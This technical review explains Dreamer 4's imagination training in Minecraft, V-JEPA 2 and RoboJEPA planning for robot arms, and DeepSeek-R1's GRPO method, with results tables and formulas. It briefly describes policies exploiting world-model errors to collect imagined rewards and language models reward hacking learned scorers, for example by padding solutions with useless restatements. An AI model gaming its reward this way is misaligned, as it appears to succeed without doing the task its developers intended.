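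The dynamics model has few examples of rare actions, so its predictions about them are the least reliable. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to collect imagined rewards that come from prediction errors, a failure known as model exploitation. In He and colleagues' experiments, MuZero's policy network similarly kept the search near familiar actions.

The penalty also discourages good strategies that people rarely use. Its effect on the results is hard to judge because none of the agents that Hafner and colleagues compare was trained in imagination without the penalty.

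### Seven diamonds in a thousand hours

Each agent played 1,000 one-hour test episodes in the real game, starting each one in a new random world with no tools or materials. The table shows the share of episodes in which an agent obtained each item.

| Agent | Log | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 84.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
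| Cloning from scratch | 97.3% | 86.5% | 53.8% | 26.5% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on Gemma 3 | 98.5% | 94.1% | 76.7% | 46.3% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on the world model | 99.6% | 97.3% | 89.4% | 62.9% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 99.1% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get a diamond in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, but it got one in only 7 of 1,000 episodes. With so few successes, the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 1.4%. It is still probably higher than the rate for the other agents, which got no diamonds. If Dreamer 4 and the next best agent were equally good, Dreamer 4 would get all seven diamonds only once in 128 times.

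The last stage, finding a diamond, was by far the hardest. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes, after 13 minutes on average, which left more than 45 minutes for the search. At most one in 41 of those episodes produced a diamond. The policy works from the same 9.6 seconds of context as the dynamics model, so it may have dug through the same ground more than once, but Hafner and colleagues don't analyse the failures.

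The last two rows show what imagination training added, because the agent cloned on the world model is Dreamer 4 before that phase. The two agents do about equally well up to the stone pickaxe. After that, imagination training helps more and more, raising the iron pickaxe rate from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also cuts the average time to the iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

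Learning to predict video made a larger difference. Cloning from scratch produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, while the same method on top of the pretrained world model produced one in 16.9%. Che and colleagues found that training on wrong targets can help an agent nearly as much as training on right ones, and this comparison did not include an agent trained on wrong targets. The pretrained agent had also seen all the recordings, while the agent trained from scratch had seen only the clips in which a player completed a task. Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, had an iron pickaxe rate of 11.2% despite using far more data and computation, which is some evidence that the type of pretraining matters.

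VPT learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 had, with actions guessed by another network. But VPT has no task input, so nobody could tell it what to do next. Agents trained from scratch by behavioral cloning made a stone pickaxe in 53.8% of episodes with a task input and 8.8% without one. A good part of Dreamer 4's lead over VPT therefore comes from the researchers' list of tasks.

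### Playing inside the predictions

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model by having a person play inside it as if it were the game. The 16 tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4. The same test yielded 5 completed tasks in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model from the companies Decart and Etched, and none in Lucid, another Minecraft world model. After the player placed a few blocks of a wall, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. It had apparently learned what Minecraft buildings look like without learning that each block needs an action.

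In Dreamer 4's predicted video, items in the player's inventory are also sometimes unclear or turn into something else, which matters in a game about making tools. The model's memory lasts 9.6 seconds, six times as long as that of the best earlier model, but this is still so short that a player who turns away from a house for ten seconds may see a different one when they turn back.

The play test suggests that the world model handles ordinary behaviour well, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. The player was trying to complete a task, whereas training favours any behaviour with a high predicted reward, including behaviour that exploits the model's mistakes.

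Another experiment measured how many recorded actions the dynamics model needs. All versions trained on the full 2,541 hours of video, but only some of those hours included the mouse and keyboard record. Hafner and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them. They used two measures of how closely predicted frames match real ones, one based on individual pixels and one on visual structure.

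| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy | Structural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

So 100 hours of video with actions, or 4% of the total, were nearly enough. Most of what the model has to learn, such as what happens to a tree when someone chops it, is visible in the video without the key presses. What the model learned about actions also carried over to places it had seen only in plain video. Hafner and colleagues trained a model with actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, and plain video for the Nether and the End, which look very different. In those two places it reached 76% on pixels and 80% on structure.

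This matters for robots because the internet has a lot of video, but almost none of it records what the muscles or motors did. However, the scores cover only 16 frames, less than a second of play, and no agent was trained inside these models. The diamond agent had the actions for all its recordings. Hafner and colleagues also trained a world model on 180 hours of robot video, but did not train a robot policy in it. People could use the model to make an imagined arm pick up objects and flip a bowl.

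### What DreamerV3 could correct

The three earlier versions of Dreamer, the first from 2019, also trained their policies in imagination, but they collected new data during training. DreamerV3 learned to get diamonds in Minecraft from 1,400 hours of its own play, without human recordings. New play could therefore correct errors in its world model, as it does for MuZero. Dreamer 4 has no such correction, so any error left in its world model after pretraining remains throughout imagination training.

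This difference affects how the two agents treat unusual actions. DreamerV3's loss includes a term that rewards variety in the policy's choices, which makes sense for an agent that can find out what those choices lead to. Dreamer 4 replaces that term with the penalty for departing from human behaviour.

The diamond results of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 are hard to compare. DreamerV3 had simpler controls and could craft an item with a single command, while Dreamer 4 has to use the mouse in the game's menus. DreamerV3 also received a list of its inventory along with a 64×64-pixel image, while Dreamer 4 receives only the screen image. VPT also obtained diamonds after OpenAI trained it by having it play the game, which took 194,000 hours of play.

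### Replications and successors in 2026

Several developers have built their own versions of Dreamer 4, or of parts of it. The largest attempt is OpenDreamer, which three researchers published in July 2026 with computing power from the company Reactor. *OpenDreamer* (2026), a blog post by the software company Noqta, describes a working tokenizer and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters, both trained on Minecraft. The network predicts clean frames, as in the original, but OpenDreamer's developers measure its error on the difference between frame and noise, which had given Hafner and colleagues worse video. In July, OpenDreamer did not yet include the policy or the reinforcement learning. *Dreamer-MC*, another Minecraft version, also covers only the world model. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* does include imagination training, but its published agent learned just one small task, catching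 a ball in a cup. These projects support the claim that others can rebuild the world model, but none of them tests the diamond result.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, used Dreamer 4's design to study where such a model goes wrong. They trained a version with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of video from simulated robots and simple games. The model's errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data. When shown a maze it had never seen, the model could put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training. In Pong, it sometimes moved the ball back into play after a point. It could also ignore the action and show a likely video instead.

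These errors can look realistic, but Hansen and Wang found ways to detect them without knowing the true outcome. One is to decode a predicted latent state into a picture, encode the picture again and check whether the result matches the original state. Another is to predict the same frame several times from different noise and check whether the predictions agree. A third is to measure how much the prediction changes between denoising steps. All three signals had a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the real error.

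They then used the first signal to choose what to record next in ten unfamiliar tasks. They tested the models by planning with them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Extra recordings (50 per task) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model seems unreliable | 0.325 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Taking random actions without any model scored 0.118. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but the kind of recording clearly matters as well as the amount. This is relevant to Dreamer 4, whose recordings all come from people playing normally, and it gives some support to the reasoning behind the penalty. However, Hansen and Wang did not train a policy in imagination, and their model is much smaller than Dreamer 4.

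Some newer systems go back to collecting data during training. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies inside a video model and then feeds the improved policy's rollouts back into that model. Its developers do this because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy gets into. Hafner and colleagues had suggested adding a small amount of corrective data from the real environment. The survey also covers Horizon Imagination, which denoises several future frames at once to reduce the compute needed for long rollouts.

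Two of Dreamer 4's creators are now trying the approach on robots at Embo, a company founded in April 2026, with Danijar Hafner as chief executive and Wilson Yan as chief technology officer (刘, 2026, *英伟达投了！华人科学家造具身大脑，融资8亿元*). Embo (2026) announced $110 million in funding in November. It plans to train one model on internet video, adapt it with data from its own humanoid robots and then let it practise in imagined scenarios. Because it uses real robot data, this plan is less strict than the diamond test. Embo's announcement gives no results.

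## V-JEPA 2: choosing robot actions by their predicted result

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, makes predictions before every movement and has no policy, whereas Dreamer 4 predicts video only while its policy is in training. A person sets the task by supplying a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup on the other side of the table. The system then searches for the arm movement whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. It doesn't need a reward or practice at the task.

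### Predicting a summary of the scene

V-JEPA 2 predicts a latent state instead of pixels. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design with two networks. An encoder turns video into numbers, and a predictor fills in the numbers for parts of the video that are hidden from it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) expect these numbers to capture the path of a moving object but not the position of each blade of grass. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), such a model can also ignore changes in lighting and background.

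The summary of a 256 by 256 pixel frame has 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 colour values in the picture itself. But the model doesn't have to predict every detail of the picture. Details that can't be predicted from the rest of the scene only add to the training error, so training pushes the encoder to drop them. No person decides which details it drops, and a planner can't use the ones that are missing.

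In training, the encoder sees a video with random patches missing, and the predictor has to supply the summary of those patches. The loss is

$$\left\lVert P\big(\Delta,E_{\theta}(x)\big)-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\right\rVert_1$$

where x is the video with the gaps, y is the whole video and Δ marks where the gaps are. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the bars add up the absolute differences over the missing patches.

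The encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every scene the same summary. Two features of the training work against that. The "sg" in the formula stands for stop-gradient, which means that training can move the prediction towards the target but can't move the target towards the prediction. And the target comes from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's:

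$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta$$

With m just below 1, the targets change slowly, so the first encoder can't quickly move them towards a constant. This makes the trivial solution hard to reach but still possible, because identical summaries would give zero loss. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes another way to discourage this solution, by adding a loss term that increases when summaries vary too little between scenes.

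Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) trained the first V-JEPA this way in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*. For V-JEPA 2, Meta's researchers increased the training data from 2 million videos to 22 million, more than a million hours, and enlarged the encoder to a billion parameters. They tested the model on kitchen videos that stop one second before the cook starts a new action. A small network using V-JEPA 2's output had the right action among its five predictions 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

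### Adding the robot's actions

Internet video doesn't include motor commands, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from the public DROID dataset. In these recordings, people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

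The predictor learns to predict the encoder's summary of the next frame from the earlier frames and actions. It also learns to predict two steps ahead from its own first prediction, which makes it less sensitive to its own errors. The recordings have no labels for the task or for success, and they include failures, such as failed grasps, which are still correct examples of what a movement does.

### Planning by repeated sampling

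To choose a movement, the system goes through these steps:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. It draws 800 random actions from bell curves centred on no movement. When it plans several steps ahead, it draws whole sequences of actions.
3. The predictor computes the latent state that would follow each one.
4. The planner scores each action by the distance between that predicted state and the goal's: $\lVert P(a;s,z)-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_1$, where s is the position of the hand and z is the encoded image.
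5. It keeps the actions with the smallest distances, moves the bell curves to their average and sets the width to match their spread. Then it draws again. It does this for ten rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the final average, takes a new picture and starts over.

This search is called the cross-entropy method. Suppose the hand has to move 8 cm to the right and the planner first draws moves of −6, −2, 1, 5 and 9 cm. With an accurate world model, the best two are 5 and 9, so the next round centres on 7 with a spread of 2. If that round produces 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the planner keeps 7 and 8, and the third round centres on 7.5 with a spread of 0.5.

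The real predictor is less exact. When Assran and colleagues scored possible movements for a goal 10 cm away, a movement of about 5 cm in the right direction scored best. The robot can make up the difference because it plans again after every movement, and in reaching tests its hand came within 4 cm of the goal. The researchers also limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones are rare in the training data. Dreamer 4's penalty for unusual behaviour serves the same purpose.

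### Success rates and planning time

The tests took place in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each. The comparison system, Octo, is a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. It had learned from more than a million recordings of robots and then from all of DROID. These are the averages over both laboratories:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
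| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. That whole range is far above Octo's result with the cup, but the difference in carrying the box could easily be due to chance.

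Assran and colleagues also ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had trained to take robot actions as input. They compared it with V-JEPA 2-AC in one laboratory, where Cosmos reached target positions in 80% of trials and both models grasped the box in 20%. Cosmos never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%.

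On a single graphics card, Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds, which the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) calls a 15-fold advantage. A pick-and-place trial has 18 steps, so planning takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. V-JEPA 2-AC also tried 800 actions in each round, while Cosmos tried only 80, so each V-JEPA 2-AC prediction took about 1/150 of the time.

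Avoiding pixels explains only part of V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage over Cosmos. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and builds each prediction in many denoising steps, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC is much smaller and runs once. Dreamer 4 predicts viewable video in real time, although on a more powerful chip. Cosmos may also have failed more often because its slower predictions limited it to fewer samples. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had had much time to make it work.

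### What people still had to do

In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one movement ahead. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it three photographs to match in turn: the hand gripping the object, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Given only the last photograph, it could have moved the empty hand to its final position and left the object where it was. People therefore supplied the long-range part of the plan, as they did with Dreamer 4's list of 25 tasks.

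Looking further ahead is hard for two reasons. Prediction errors build up with each step, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

The camera's position also matters. V-JEPA 2-AC isn't told where the camera is, so it has to infer from the picture which way the arm will go when told to move forward. Often the robot's base is out of view and the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments. The model had never seen either laboratory, but this setup was adjusted to suit it.

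LeCun co-authored newer work on this kind of mismatch. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method that lets a world model adapt during planning, for instance when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

### RoboJEPA: more data and one photograph

Meta's successor, RoboJEPA, appeared in October 2026. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, and the training data include 6,692 hours of robot recordings with actions, from 12 kinds of robot. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, wanted to know how much a latent world model gains from more computation. They found that its error over nine predicted steps follows the curve

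$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

where C is the computation used in training and E is the error that no amount of computation would remove. They fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters. It then predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on DROID to within 0.0006, three times as closely as an ordinary power law. The largest models are already close to E, so Zholus and colleagues expect further gains to depend more on new and varied data than on size.

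In simulation, some abilities needed much more training than others. Models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ operations and hold on to an object while moving after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²². Pushing an object took about 10²², with success meaning only that the object had moved towards its target. Getting around the obstacle also required a change in training. Models trained to predict two steps ahead did poorly at it, and larger ones often did no better than smaller ones. When the final phase of training included ten-step predictions, performance on this task rose steadily with computation.

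Zholus and colleagues tested RoboJEPA on a real robot arm alongside π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, two policies trained to imitate demonstrations and follow written instructions. RoboJEPA received a single photograph of the desired final state.

| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
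| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The imitation policies did best on the hardest task and badly on the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because DROID is mostly pick-and-place and words such as "lift" rarely appear in it. They treat these figures as context, not as a fair comparison, because the systems received different kinds of goals and had different training. The imitation policies had extra training on DROID, while RoboJEPA learned from a data mixture that includes it. RoboJEPA's 27% is also well below V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place rates, but V-JEPA 2-AC had two extra photographs to guide it. Planning several steps ahead with the largest model takes several seconds on many GPUs running in parallel.

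### LeCun's design and his case for it

The plan behind these systems comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that Yann LeCun published in June 2022 while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Three of its modules do the planning:

- The world model predicts the states that would follow a sequence of actions.
- The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is lower for better states. Part of it is fixed by the designers, and part is a learned estimate of future costs.
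- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest total cost.

V-JEPA 2-AC has a simple cost, the distance to the photograph, and a simple actor, the sampling procedure. LeCun also proposed a hierarchy, which *VJEPA* (2026) summarises as predictions at several levels and timescales. A higher level could plan for the robot to grip the cup before moving it, a sequence that V-JEPA 2-AC got from the extra photographs. Whether a fixed cost would keep such an agent safe is a separate question.

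The language model is one of two rival approaches that LeCun argues against. At a conference in July 2026, he said that a child learns more about the world from watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The robot experiments don't test that claim, and it isn't a reason to prefer JEPA to video generators, which also learn from video.

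The other rival is the video generator. *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), from LeCun's new company AMI Labs, acknowledges that generating the next piece of data has worked very well for text, but argues that cameras and other sensors produce too much unpredictable detail for the same approach. In September, LeCun called predicting pixels a false problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. The comparison with Cosmos supports this view on planning speed, but Dreamer 4 is evidence that a model that can render its predictions as images may still be fast enough to train an agent.

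### The case for video and for imitation

Developers of video models can start from large generators that others have trained. Generated video also has the same format as camera output, so they can use it to train or test any policy that takes images. Only a program that reads V-JEPA 2's particular summaries can use its predictions. Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate video generator to view RoboJEPA's predictions, and that generator invents three of every four frames.

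Imitation has the advantage of not needing to search. A trained policy produces an action directly, while V-JEPA 2-AC makes 8,000 predictions to choose each one. Imitation policies can also learn from the same robot recordings as a world model. If those recordings contain enough good demonstrations of a task, prediction may not add much, and π₀.₅'s lead in pick-and-place is consistent with this. V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo suggests that prediction does help, but Octo is an older policy.

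Some researchers now combine the approaches. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) keeps a V-JEPA encoder and trains two networks together, one that predicts future summaries and one that outputs actions. τ₀-VLA uses a world model to choose between subtasks that a policy proposes. Zholus and colleagues also list the lack of a policy as a limitation of RoboJEPA, whose search starts with actions drawn uniformly at random.

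### AMI Labs and the robot makers in late 2026

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and that preprints from LeCun's circle in May found current models to be brittle. Michael Rabbat, a co-author of V-JEPA 2 who now leads AMI's work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). The Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* puts a commercial product about five years away. The best measured evidence for LeCun's approach on robots therefore still comes from his former employer, Meta.

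Runway, a company known for video generation, released the weights of Praxis-1 in November 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot actions together. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) names three launch partners, which make a humanoid for heavy lifting, an industrial arm and a two-armed packing station. The partnerships show that robot makers want to try such a model, but not how often it succeeds. Dyna Robotics has published measurements for Dyna-2, a similar model trained on more than a million hours of human and robot video. According to Zholus and colleagues, Dyna measured how well the model predicts actions, and a good score on recordings doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish its task.

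World Labs sells generated three-dimensional scenes, and its *Research & Insights* page lists a July 2026 post on worlds for training robots. ClawBeat describes the company's robotics work as closer to a demonstration than a product.

The British company Wayve has scaled its GAIA video models for driving to billions of parameters. Developers can use them to generate traffic situations they choose and to evaluate driving software without putting a car on the road. This is one of the more natural uses of a video world model, since crashes are too rare and dangerous to collect on purpose. But it requires the model to be accurate in situations that its training data barely cover. Zholus and colleagues note that Wayve has not published technical details for the versions after GAIA-2, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well results in the simulator predict performance on the street.

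## DeepSeek-R1: training a reasoner without a world model

V-JEPA 2 needs a learned predictor because nobody can write down exactly what a camera will show after a robot arm moves. A language model working on a mathematics problem doesn't have this difficulty. Its state is the question plus everything it has written so far, its action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added, so a world model would have nothing to learn. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens and none from the environment.

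The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, together with R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason purely by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had no world model, no tree search and no learned estimate of how well a solution was going.

### The value of a half-finished solution

After ten lines of algebra, the state is known exactly, but it may be unclear whether those lines lead anywhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the value of a partial solution s as the probability that it ends in a correct answer. One way to estimate this is to finish the solution M times and average the rewards:

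$$V(s)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(\text{completion}_m)$$

If 12 of 16 completions are correct, the value is about 0.75, with a standard error of 0.11. Sampling 16 completions after each of 50 steps would take 800 for a single answer.

MuZero avoids this with a network that estimates values directly. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models before R1, also trains a value network, typically about as large as the language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) argues that such a network is hard to train for long reasoning because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. For example, a mistake in line 10 may not matter if line 30 corrects it.

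The DeepSeek-R1 paper compares PPO with its own method on competition mathematics, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO has a setting, λ, that works much like the one in Dreamer 4's training target. With λ at the common value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than the paper's method. With λ at 1, where the estimates for later states drop out of the calculation, PPO nearly matched it.

### One reward per answer

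R1-Zero gets its main reward after it finishes its response. For a mathematics question, a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. Researchers call a reward from a reliable check like this a verifiable reward. R1-Zero also gets a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers, but no part of its training scores the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training data because proofs are difficult to check.

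Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns these rewards into a training signal without a value network. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case. The advantage of answer i measures how much better its reward is than the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Leaving out the format reward, these are the advantages in a group of 16:

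| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures carry a lot of weight in training. If all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from it. The starting model therefore has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a question 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the question 1% of the time, the chance is 15%.

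Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a wrong answer with nine good steps makes all nine less likely. Over many answers, however, the steps that lead to correct answers more often become more likely. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers begin with a substitution and 3 of them are correct, while the other 8 begin by squaring both sides and 1 is correct. The average advantage is then +0.29 for the substitution and −0.29 for squaring, so training favours the better first step although nothing has evaluated the step itself. A single group gives a noisy comparison, but R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers.

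The full objective, which training tries to make large, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_i\Big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_{\theta}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

Here q is the question, o is an answer and ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much in one update. In the first round of reinforcement learning for the final DeepSeek-R1, ε was 10, so the limit took effect only once a good answer had become eleven times as likely.

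The last term, like Dreamer 4's penalty, discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy of itself. Dreamer 4's reference stays fixed, but Guo and colleagues replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero can drift much further from where it started. This is less risky than it would be for Dreamer 4, because R1-Zero has no world model whose errors it could exploit.

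### Results in January 2025 and the recipe since

The original January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 9.3%. The expanded version gives R1-Zero's single-answer accuracy as 77.9% and reports that accuracy jumped after the team doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

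R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, and it more often checked its work and tried other approaches within an answer. Some of what a search program would do therefore happens in the text the model writes.

*Nature* published the work in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led the team to describe the model in less human terms and add details about its training data. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues called GRPO and similar methods without a value network the default for training language models. They say this is because a language model can write many answers to the same question without resource-intensive interaction with the outside world, and because leaving out the value network saves a lot of memory.

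A pretrained language model predicts the next token, which is the policy's own action, rather than an environment's response to that action. This counts against another view that Yang and colleagues mention, that one could call the model a world model of language, because it has learned to predict text, and call the later reinforcement learning model-based.

The recipe has limits. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,875 further training steps raised a small model's average score on six mathematics tests only from 61.70% to 62.02%. Several research groups have argued that such training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts. Both are reasons to look for better ways to explore solutions during training.

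### What DeepSeek tried first

Guo and colleagues tried tree search early in the project, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They prompted the model to mark the separate steps of its reasoning, and a pretrained value network guided a search over those steps. They then trained both the language model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives two reasons why tree search failed to scale. The first is the size of the search space. A Go position has at most 361 moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times per answer. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The second is the value network, which guides every step of the search. AlphaGo improved because its value network kept improving,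 and DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text.

The number of tokens is probably the smaller obstacle, since most tokens are very unlikely at any given point. A search can also branch on whole steps instead of single tokens, or consider only a sample of the options, as Sampled MuZero does. A bad value network is harder to work around because it misdirects the search.

The team also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether a step is correct is even harder. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive at scale. A learned scorer can also lead to reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being better. For example, it could fill a solution with correct but useless restatements of the problem.

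DeepSeek's other training supports this last concern. The final stage for DeepSeek-R1 used a reward model for human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* similarly contrasts human preferences, which are subjective, with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

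Guo and colleagues give no scores for either failed attempt and say that their experience doesn't show the methods can't work. They also found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers. The trouble with value networks may be partly due to settings. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has less than 1% of its full weight, so it barely affects the early part of a long answer. Yang and colleagues describe two later methods, VC-PPO and VAPO, that correct this and benefit clearly from a value network on long reasoning tasks.

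### Tree search without a value network

DeepSearch puts tree search into training and does without the value network that gave DeepSeek trouble. Wu and colleagues applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The method works as follows:

1. The model proposes several possible next steps for a partial solution and continues until it reaches final answers or a depth limit.
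2. A program checks the answers. A correct one scores +1 and a wrong or unfinished one −1.
3. The score passes back along the path, with more weight on later steps. If no answer is correct, the search uses the wrong answer that the model was most confident in.
4. The search compares all the unexplored ends of the tree, chooses the most promising and continues from there.

Training then scores each step of the answer separately, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one score. After 50 training steps, which took 330 GPU hours, the model's average on the six tests rose from 61.70% to 62.95%. Ordinary training had reached only 62.02% after 1,883 extra GPU hours. The starting model had already taken about 24,000 GPU hours to train, so the saving applies only to the last stretch of training.

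The results depended heavily on the design of the search. Wu and colleagues' first version, with a simpler scoring rule, lowered the average to 60.27%, worse than no search at all. One tree takes about 18 minutes to build, so they search only on problems the model solves less than a quarter of the time, and they save correct solutions for reuse. DeepSeek could easily have tried a version of tree search that fails even though a better one exists. But a gain of 1.25 points on a small model is weak evidence that search would have improved R1.

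Later work often uses a lighter method. The model writes a few complete answers, then branches off from points inside them, so it doesn't have to rewrite the beginning that the branches share. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) found in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* that this yields a correct answer with fewer tokens than independent attempts do. Their method, DATPO, branches at the start of sentences where the model is most uncertain, and branches more on harder questions. The value of a branching point is the share of the answers continuing from it that are correct. If half of the answers from one point are correct, and three quarters are correct after a particular continuation, that continuation gets an advantage of 0.25.

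They trained two small models and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on a single try and the share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 64 tries, depending on the set.

| Training | 3B model, one try | 3B model, at least once | 4B model, one try | 4B model, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 37.3% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 48.2% | 30.1% | 58.3% |
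| TreeRL | 21.7% | 46.1% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| DATPO | 22.4% | 54.9% | 31.3% | 60.4% |

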